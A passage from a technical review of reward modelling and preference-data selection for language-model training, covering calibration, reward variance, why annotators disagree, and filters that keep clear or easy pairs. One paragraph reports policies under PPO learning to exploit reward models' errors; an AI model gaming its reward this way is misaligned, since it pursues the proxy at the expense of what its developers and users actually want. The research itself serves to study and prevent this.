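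Developers can correct calibration after training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and an offset to held-out labels. For a pair of responses, the offset must be zero because swapping the responses must reverse the prediction. After training on pairs where all three annotators agreed, the right multiplier is one third, and applying it to the rewards also restores their original balance with $\beta$. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead applied histogram binning to existing reward models, replacing each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin. Binning corrects the probabilities for pairs but does not produce a corrected score for each response.

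Spread is how far apart the scores are for responses that the policy is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the variance of the reward over the policy's responses to a prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random responses. Tripling the rewards makes the variance nine times as large without separating good responses from bad ones any better, so the paper puts reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

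### Which measure predicts the quality of the policy

A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to its performance in best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where most tasks involve picking the correct response out of four. It then used each model to choose among 16 responses to questions on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87.

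The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) with $\beta=0.05$. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable DPO model averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did poorly because they came from a different base model than the policy.

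Other studies also find weak correlations. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of generative reward models on three benchmarks and the performance of the resulting policies. On one benchmark, accuracies ranged only from 73% to 76%, too narrowly to distinguish the models well. A score that also assessed the reward models' written reasons had a correlation above 0.92 with policy performance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained each of several language models with 13 reward models. Plain accuracy predicted the gain in true reward less well than accuracy measures that accounted for how harmful each ranking error was, but even those measures' correlations with the gain stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

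Razin and colleagues explain that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy usually writes, the gradient is small and training is slow, even if it ranks them perfectly. They prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Other things being equal, cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

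Their main experiment took the true rewards from a large public reward model. It compared six other reward models: five smaller ones trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and a sixth that ranked responses perfectly but had low reward variance. After one pass of policy training, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was $-0.28$ on the policy's own responses and $-0.51$ on the dataset's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

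The negative correlations partly reflect the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship depends on which reward models are included. Low accuracy did harm in a second experiment with four public reward models. Training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own reward the most, but because the model was inaccurate, this did not produce a larger gain in true reward.

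The five mixtures also show how a benchmark can mislead a developer choosing training pairs. Training on only the dataset's responses, rather than only the policy's, raised accuracy on the dataset from 63% to 76%, but it lowered accuracy on the policy's responses from 66% to 59% and halved the reward variance. A filter that improves accuracy on existing pairs could have the same side effects.

Best-of-N can miss such problems. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed similarly in best-of-N on 500 prompts, but two of them quickly led to worse policies under PPO, as the policies learned to exploit the reward models' errors.

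There is less evidence on calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that better-calibrated reward models tend to be more accurate, but left the effect on trained policies to future work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured calibration during reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, using the estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Across 25,600 responses per run, this reward had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. Its calibration held up as the policy changed, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that such changes can invalidate an earlier correction. The better reward only partly translated into a better policy, because on some groups of responses neither reward gave the policy much to learn from.

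## Studies of why annotators disagree

Annotators may split on a pair because their tastes differ or because some were careless, and the cause can't be determined from the pair's preference probability. To find it, researchers have read divided pairs one by one and asked people to judge the same material twice.

### Early agreement rates

Before it built InstructGPT, OpenAI measured annotator agreement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Annotators compared summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every comparison had been equally hard, 72% agreement would mean that about 83% of annotators favoured the same summary. The researchers agreed with each other at a similar rate, 73%. Their agreement fell to 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and rose to 80% when a model wrote one and a person wrote the other. It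 reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from details that one reader had missed, although people also tend to defer to each other when they discuss a choice.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

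Unclear instructions also lower agreement. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset paper, found that its first criteria for a harmless answer were too simple. Replacing them raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%, although the underlying task did not change.

### What divided pairs contain

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines individual annotators' labels in two datasets made up mainly of real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators who could call one response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each labeled by three to five annotators who scored every response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They used the full HelpSteer2 dataset because the public version leaves out pairs with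 high disagreement.

A pair counted as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. Chance could explain those rates, since four annotators who each pick the better response with probability 0.88 would split on 40% of pairs. However, on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had an annotator who significantly preferred it. This is stronger evidence against chance, because random wavering on close pairs should mostly produce slight preferences. Significant preferences in both directions suggest a real difference of opinion or a serious mistake.

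Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes of disagreement based on 100 pairs per dataset on which annotators disagreed. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the shares of pairs with each cause add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
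| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The paper concludes from this that most disagreement reflects individual preference and not annotator error, but the coding supports a weaker claim. The last row counts mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or forgave, and there is no row for careless clicking. Because two responses nearly always differ in length or format, a careless label would probably be counted in one of the style rows. The paper also doesn't give the same shares for pairs on which annotators agreed, so readers can't tell whether length differences are any more common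 among pairs on which they disagreed. The samples are small enough that a share of 20% could easily be off by six percentage points or more.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama 3 8B. They trained one version on majority labels and the other on every annotator's label as a separate example. A reward model that had learned the preference probabilities would give similar scores to two responses when annotators were divided over which was better.

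The researchers tested this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller reward difference than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Training labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| All annotators | 0.438 | 0.489 |

All four scores are slightly below chance. Training on every label made the MultiPref model less confident, lowering its average predicted probability on high-agreement pairs from 0.79 to 0.67, but didn't make it better at identifying divided pairs. A filter that drops pairs with small absolute margins, such as Lin and colleagues' Preference Difference, would therefore keep most of the divided pairs in these datasets.

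Some splits between annotators can be predicted from the text, but ordinary reward models score near 0.5 and fail to predict them. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. If every pair had the same preference probability, splits would be pure chance, and even a perfect reward model would score near 0.5.

On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge named a winner about as often when annotators were divided (74% of pairs) as when agreement was high (73%). When one response in a divided pair complied and the other refused, the judge picked the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

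### Asking the same person twice

If annotators disagree because of lasting differences between them, each should give the same answer when asked again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this on replies to participants' own past ChatGPT questions. In each pair, one reply drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

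| First judgement | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers took this as a reason to test their models only on strong preferences, which left 291 pairs. The evidence for that decision is weak, since a 95% confidence interval for the gap between strong and slight preferences runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points. The scoring also favours strong preferences, because moving one step from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a change of mind, while a "much better" has to move two steps. People failed to repeat even their strong preferences about a quarter of the time, so some of the disagreement between annotators comes from individual annotators being inconsistent.

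Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same instability in ratings of single items. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, with an average gap of 35 points. They attributed 25 of these to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion to report. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

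Another 14 cases looked like opinions formed on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the proportions don't show how common each problem is among ordinary labels.

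Ghafouri and colleagues ran their second test on *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Annotators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. But the first version averaged 15 points higher across all annotators, so many of them may have seen a real difference between the two.

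### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how removing the least consistent annotators changes harm judgements. Their abstract reports that this flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points, but the appendix supports smaller effects.

For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. A developer who removes the inconsistent half would change the verdict on only 11.3% of prompts. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing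 one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The measure of consistency is also questionable. It is the variance of a person's ratings within a topic divided by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. A low ratio means the person rates prompts on the same topic similarly. But Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to severe, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones on the same topic could look inconsistent.

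The filter also makes the dataset stricter, because the more consistent annotators, whom it keeps, gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would improve a reward model.

### Agreement rises with confidence

Asking annotators how sure they are costs less than buying a second label. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), two panels of three people compared 150 pairs of transcripts of an AI agent serving a customer and marked each choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three annotators were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Because the order within each pair was random, these values correspond to two annotators agreeing about 77% and 64% of the time.

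Annotators' stated confidence weakly predicts their agreement. Even when all of them were certain, they disagreed on nearly a quarter of comparisons. These numbers may not carry over to other groups, because all six annotators worked for the same company and the two panels differed, with one unanimous on 59% of its pairs and the other on 44%.

Low confidence alone does not justify discarding a label. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones did, but leaving them out made the model worse.

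### What three divided pairs need

Low agreement is often taken as a sign of bad data. Three examples show why the right response depends on the pair.

Annotators can disagree because a prompt is underspecified. Suppose a user asks when Malaysia became independent. One response gives 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and the other gives 1963, when Malaysia was formed. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) uses this question to show how two answers can both be valid. If 70% of annotators choose 1957, nobody has made a mistake, and the split estimates how often users mean each date. A soft label of 0.7 preserves that estimate, which would be lost if the pair were dropped. The estimate depends on annotators resembling the users, because people in Sabah and Sarawak, which joined in 1963, may read the question differently. A response that explains both dates would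 probably be better than either one, but the reward model can learn this only from pairs that include such a response.

In one MultiPref pair, a user wants ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses and the other complies. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the compliant response. Even with a soft label of 0.6, if the starting model is equally likely to write either response and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best penalised policy will choose the compliant one 98% of the time. A narrow majority of annotators would then have decided the developer's safety rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends policy-specific guidelines for conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer should drop the pair until such a guideline exists, then have annotators relabel it under that guideline.

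In one HelpSteer2 example, an annotator missed a factual error. The user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo $n$, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who doesn't know this may well prefer that response for its confident explanation. A soft label would give weight to the annotator's mistake, and dropping the pair would discard the correct label along with the wrong one. The pair needs an annotator who knows number theory or has time to check the answer.

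When most annotators miss an error, collecting more labels from them would make things worse. If 70% of them miss it, three independent annotators will all prefer the wrong answer 34% of the time and all prefer the right one 3% of the time. Among the pairs of this kind that pass a unanimity filter, 93% will be labeled wrong.

### Minority views

A unanimity filter reduces a minority's share of the labels, whether the minority has a different taste or has spotted an error. If 30% of annotators prefer short answers and 70% prefer long ones, the minority supplies 30% of the labels on pairs that differ only in length. After a filter that requires three matching labels, it supplies 7%. The main objection to dropping divided pairs is that the filter treats people with unusual preferences as a source of noise and almost removes them from the dataset.

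The usual reply is that averaging also hides minority views, though how much it hides them depends on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, and developers train a reward model on all the labels.

| $\beta$ | Short answers, all labels | Short answers, three matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | Practically none |

At a $\beta$ of 1, the policy would write short answers as often as annotators prefer them, and filtering would do real harm. At 0.1, a more typical value, the minority's preferred answer almost disappears with or without the filter. Keeping divided pairs is then not enough to protect minority views in the policy's output, but it preserves evidence of the split, which developers need to fit separate rewards for different groups or train a reward model to represent disagreement.

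Chua and colleagues tried to measure how much is lost when developers choose a single winning response per prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants rated responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three responses and three participants per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so picking one winner would discard another that most raters accepted. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce a similar figure, about 80%. Participants could also find a response acceptable and still clearly prefer another.

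Some dissenting labels don't express a minority view, as the repeated ratings of "Hello" show. Asking the dissenters again can help identify the labels that do, but demographic information is a poor substitute for asking again. In Li and colleagues' data, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Recruiting a demographically balanced panel may still bring in more viewpoints, but it won't show a developer which labels express them.

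## Experiments that keep clear pairs

Models trained only on the clear pairs in a dataset have often beaten models trained on all of it, sometimes with a tenth of the data. Clarity may not be the reason, because a filter for clear pairs can also remove wrong labels and select pairs whose chosen responses are better.

### Filtering by Preference Difference

Lin and colleagues tested their filter on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They trained an initial reward model on all the pairs and sorted them by Preference Difference, the absolute difference between the rewards for the two responses. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest differences, then 50% and so on up to 100%, with the same mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs each time. They trained a new reward model on each subset and used it to train a policy with PPO, and did the same with random subsets of equal size. GPT-4 compared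 each policy's responses to 512 test prompts with the responses that annotators had chosen. A separate experiment used DPO.

| Model and method | Before preference training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% of pairs) | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
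| Mistral-7B, PPO | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

The last column shows the best of six proportions, which inflates the filter's results. With 512 prompts, a win rate near 80% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the best of six equally good models would score about 2 points above its true win rate. The random subsets' results are inflated in the same way, so they are a fairer comparison than the single run on all pairs. The filtered PPO models scored 6 to 9 points higher than the random subsets, more than sampling error from 512 prompts would explain, though differences between training runs could account for some of the gap.

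Lin and colleagues found that win rates generally rose as they cut the data to about 60% and fell as they cut it further. OpenLLaMA was an exception, since its best result came from the smallest subset. Lin and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained only on very clear pairs learns an oversimplified preference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) similarly suggests that pairs with large reward differences may contain simple patterns that lead a model to learn features that are not robust.

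### Larger scores, similar accuracy

On 1,000 unfiltered test pairs, the filtered and random reward models had similar accuracy. But as Lin and colleagues kept fewer training pairs, the filtered models gave the preferred response a higher probability on average, while the random models gave it a lower one. The researchers call this average probability "calibrated accuracy" and treat the rise as an improvement.

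A higher average probability for the preferred response does not always mean better calibration. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of pairs and always scores the two responses 0.85 apart. It then predicts 0.70 for the response it favours, which is perfectly calibrated. Its average probability for the preferred response is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$. Doubling every score raises that average to 0.64 and leaves accuracy at 70%, but the model now predicts 0.84 when it should predict 0.70.

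If the original reward model was underconfident, larger scores would improve its calibration, but the average probability alone can't show this. Larger scores can also weaken the penalty in PPO, so part of the gain in win rate may come from policies moving further from the starting model.

### A scorer trained on the pairs it filters

The initial reward model was trained on the label of every pair it scored. Suppose that without a pair's label, it would score response A 1 point above response B, and that training on the label moves the difference by 0.8 towards the labelled preference. If the label favours A, the Preference Difference is 1.8, and a filter with a threshold of 1 would keep the pair. If the label favours B, the Preference Difference is 0.2, and the filter would drop it. A single label probably has a smaller effect in practice, but in the same direction.

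The filter may therefore remove labels that contradict the rest of the dataset, even though the Preference Difference ignores the label's direction. Removing the mistakes among them would help, but removing the genuine contrary labels that Bradley-Terry predicts inflates the rewards.

Two of Lin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they reversed the filter and kept the pairs with the smallest differences, the resulting reward models were less than 50% accurate. Random labels would give about 50%, so a lower figure suggests that wrong labels outnumbered right ones. On the pairs with the smallest differences, GPT-4's twelve repeated judgements also agreed with the human labels less than half the time.

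These judgements are weaker evidence that people would agree on pairs with a large Preference Difference, because they come from twelve calls to one model rather than from twelve annotators. GPT-4 also judged the final policies, so if the reward models share its biases, both this check and the win rates will look better than they should.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained ten reward models on the same pairs and found that, even after this training, the models on average gave the higher score to the response labeled worse in some pairs. A filter based on the absolute score difference keeps these pairs when the difference is large.

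### Pairs whose labels the scorer rejects

Deng and colleagues measured how training on such pairs affects a model. They used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B on sets of 2,000 pairs, selected by signed margins from datasets of Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF dialogues and UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 61,000 prompts with responses from various models, rated by a language model rather than people. The explicit margins came from a public reward model, and the implicit ones from a small DPO model that the researchers trained on 2,000 random pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

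| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit margin, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Explicit margin, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
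| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both margins combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

The most negative pairs gave worse results than random pairs in all six cases, usually by a wide margin. Near-zero pairs also did worse than random ones every time, but by at most 10 points. A developer using these datasets would therefore gain most by removing strongly negative pairs.

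The pairs with the most positive margins beat random ones in four cases out of six. One exception, the explicit margin on HH-RLHF, is 2 points below random, well within the sampling error for 400 test prompts. In the other, on Reddit summaries, the pairs with the highest implicit margins gave a win rate 16 points below random, which is too large a gap to be sampling error. A scorer trained on 2,000 pairs can therefore be wrong about what makes a good summary even where its margins are large.

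A large margin is useful only if the scorer measures something close to quality. Deng and colleagues also tried a third margin, based on how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response. Training on the pairs with the most positive margins gave worse results than training on random pairs on all three datasets. On Reddit summaries, it gave a win rate of only 1.8%, while training on the pairs with the most negative margins gave 55.3%, which was better than random.

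### Combining two margins into one probability

On UltraFeedback, explicit and implicit margins were only weakly correlated, and many pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones. Deng and colleagues therefore combine the two. Let $p_i$ be the probability, according to scorer $i$, that the label is correct. If the label is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, and the scorers' errors are independent given the truth, the odds from the $K$ scorers multiply, which gives

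$$P(\text{label correct}) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i}{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i + \prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)}$$

With Bradley-Terry probabilities, $p_i=\sigma(m_i)$, this formula would simply add the margins, because the odds from each scorer are $e^{m_i}$. Deng and colleagues use a straight line instead:

$$p_i = \frac{\min(\max(m_i,L),U)-L}{U-L}$$

They set $L$ to $-2$ and choose $U$ for each scorer so that very few pairs lie above it. The table assumes that $U$ is 10 for both scorers.

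| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Two probabilities | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 9 | −2 | 0.92 and 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | 1 and 0.08 | 1 |

In the third row, both scorers agree with the label, but the combined probability that the label is correct is only 0.10 because, with these bounds, any margin below 4 counts as evidence against it. The result is useful for ranking pairs but isn't a real probability.

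The rule is meant to mark a pair down if either scorer gives it a low margin, and it mostly does. A margin of $-2$ or lower from one scorer usually brings the result to zero, even if the other scorer's margin is high. The last row is an exception, because a margin at the upper bound outweighs almost any low margin. Few pairs reach that bound, so this should rarely matter. The independence assumption is a bigger concern, because the formula counts the same bias twice if both scorers favour long answers.

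The combination of explicit and implicit margins did best on Reddit summaries, where its win rate was 83.3%, compared with 66.3% for the explicit margin alone and 30.8% for the implicit margin alone.

### Training on a tenth of UltraFeedback

Deng and colleagues then trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a lightly fine-tuned one ("Base") and Meta's finished chat model ("Instruct"), on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback. A second dataset used the same prompts but paired the best and worst of five responses from the Instruct model, as ranked by another reward model. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

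| Training pairs | Base, original responses | Instruct, original responses | Base, Llama responses | Instruct, Llama responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 random | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Highest explicit margins | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Highest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| Highest combined probability | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All pairs | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

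The combined filter beat training on all pairs in every column, by 1.4 to 4.1 points. Its lead over the better single margin was at most 1.3 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5. Combining margins is still a reasonable precaution, because the implicit margin did better on the original responses and the explicit margin on the Llama ones, and a developer can't know in advance which will work better.

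On three further models, the gain over training on all pairs was 8.0 points for Mistral-7B, 6.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B and only 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B. Deng and colleagues ran each experiment once because they considered such experiments costly and relatively robust. The smaller gains could therefore be due to chance.

Filtering also helped when the model generated its own training data. The experiment ran three rounds of DPO, with new responses to 20,000 prompts each round. Keeping only the best 5,000 pairs raised the Base model's final win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% and the Instruct model's from 44.5% to 48.5%.

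### Difficult pairs and model size

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation for why filtering helps. It argues that some pairs are too difficult for a given model to learn from, even when the labels are correct.

They first measured difficulty by the training step after which a model reliably favours the chosen response. Across 40 runs with four models and different training data, 300 test pairs were learned in much the same order. Since this measure requires constant testing during training, the researchers replaced it with a cheaper one:

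1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model with DPO on each half.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss on the pairs in the other half.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, which makes six models in total, and average each pair's three losses.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss and train the final model on them, from easiest to most difficult.

No model scores a pair it has trained on, which avoids the main flaw in Lin and colleagues' design. The loss is low when the implicit margin is high, so dropping the most difficult pairs is almost the same as keeping the pairs with the highest margins. The difficult pairs include both close pairs and pairs whose labels contradict the models' scores.

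In experiments with four models and two datasets, performance rose while the models trained on easier pairs and fell once they reached the difficult ones. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the gain came from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from the order of the easy ones.

To test whether larger models can handle more difficult pairs, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, with ten runs per size. They fitted a curve to the results and found that the best share of the data to train on was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion.

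The trend may partly reflect better sorting by the larger scorers. Each model size had its own scorers, and the larger ones are probably better at telling wrong labels from subtle but correct ones. If they rank the wrong labels last, the best cut-off will come later, even if the larger model is no better at learning from difficult pairs.

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for prompts. It rated a prompt as difficult if a model's own responses to it received low rewards on average. Training on the most difficult quarter of prompts gave one model a length-controlled win rate of 24.2%, compared with 29.5% for an equal number of easier prompts. For the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 34.3% and 34.8%. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so the difference between them comes from their earlier training, not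 their size.

### Difficult or mislabelled

Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs to test whether wrong labels explained the harm. Performance still fell, and they concluded that label noise is not the main cause. But flipping all these labels can only help if most of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping would leave 70% wrong. The test therefore doesn't rule out harm from wrong labels on a sizeable minority of these pairs.

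A more selective test flipped only the labels that contradicted a separate reward model's scores. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. The result is better evidence for Gao and colleagues' view, but explicit and implicit margins often conflict, so the test may have left unflipped many of the labels that the implicit scorers rejected.

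Their own examples suggest a mixture of correct and incorrect labels. Pairs near the point where performance began to fall had correct labels but required specific skills, such as adding two large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the very end of the ranking, the researchers found labels that were probably wrong. In one pair, the user asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip, and the label favours a response that adds an unrequested description of the route over one that only punctuates the phrase.

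Deng and colleagues' training curves also suggest that the most difficult pairs, those with the most negative margins, conflict with the rest of the data rather than being too subtle for a model to learn. When they trained only on these pairs, the loss fell as quickly as it did on pairs with the most positive margins. The loss stayed high on pairs with margins near zero.

### What dropping difficult pairs costs

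Gao and colleagues trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback and compared the results with published figures for ordinary DPO on the full dataset. The table also shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All | 15.1% | 12.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Easiest half | 27.1% | 28.9% | 14.5% |
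| Llama-3-8B | All | 18.2% | 15.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Easiest half | 24.9% | 25.3% | 48.8% |

The gains in win rate are large, but differences in training settings may explain some of them. Raw win rates rose more than length-controlled ones, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses.

Accuracy in mathematics drops partly because many of the difficult pairs that the filter removes involve calculation, so the model gets less practice. Gao and colleagues add that Mistral often found the right answer but wrote it in a conversational style that the benchmark doesn't accept. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of the easiest 50% raised Mistral's accuracy to 28.6%. A developer who filters by difficulty should therefore check which subjects disappear from the data, because a chat benchmark may not reveal the drop in accuracy.

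Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had mixed results with the same method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. The method raised Llama-3-8B's raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but slightly lowered the length-controlled rate, from 9.4% to 8.9%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled rate fell from 19.5% to 3.3%. Pang and colleagues don't explain this drop. One possible cause is the low $\beta$ of 0.01 in Gao and colleagues' recipe, since Deng and colleagues' training also became unstable at that value.

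### Clear preferences or better responses

Pang and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of close pairs from that of contrary labels. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The same ratings had determined which response was chosen, so the chosen response was never rated below the rejected one. The group with the largest differences gave the best results and the group with the smallest gave the worst. Contrary labels therefore don't fully explain why close pairs give worse results, at least as far as the ratings can identify such labels.

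A large rating difference usually means the chosen response is very good, the rejected one is very bad, or both. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that increasing the contrast between the responses helps largely because it improves the chosen one. If so, a developer could do better by selecting pairs with excellent chosen responses than by selecting pairs with large margins. The filters above would discard a pair of excellent responses because its margin is small.

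Pang and colleagues' results with an alternative to discarding close pairs are consistent with this. They trained with DPO on the clearer pairs, then used ordinary supervised training on only the chosen responses from the roughly 7,400 closest pairs. The second step noticeably raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate, to 14.4%, but when they applied it to about half of the dataset, the rate fell to 3.8%.

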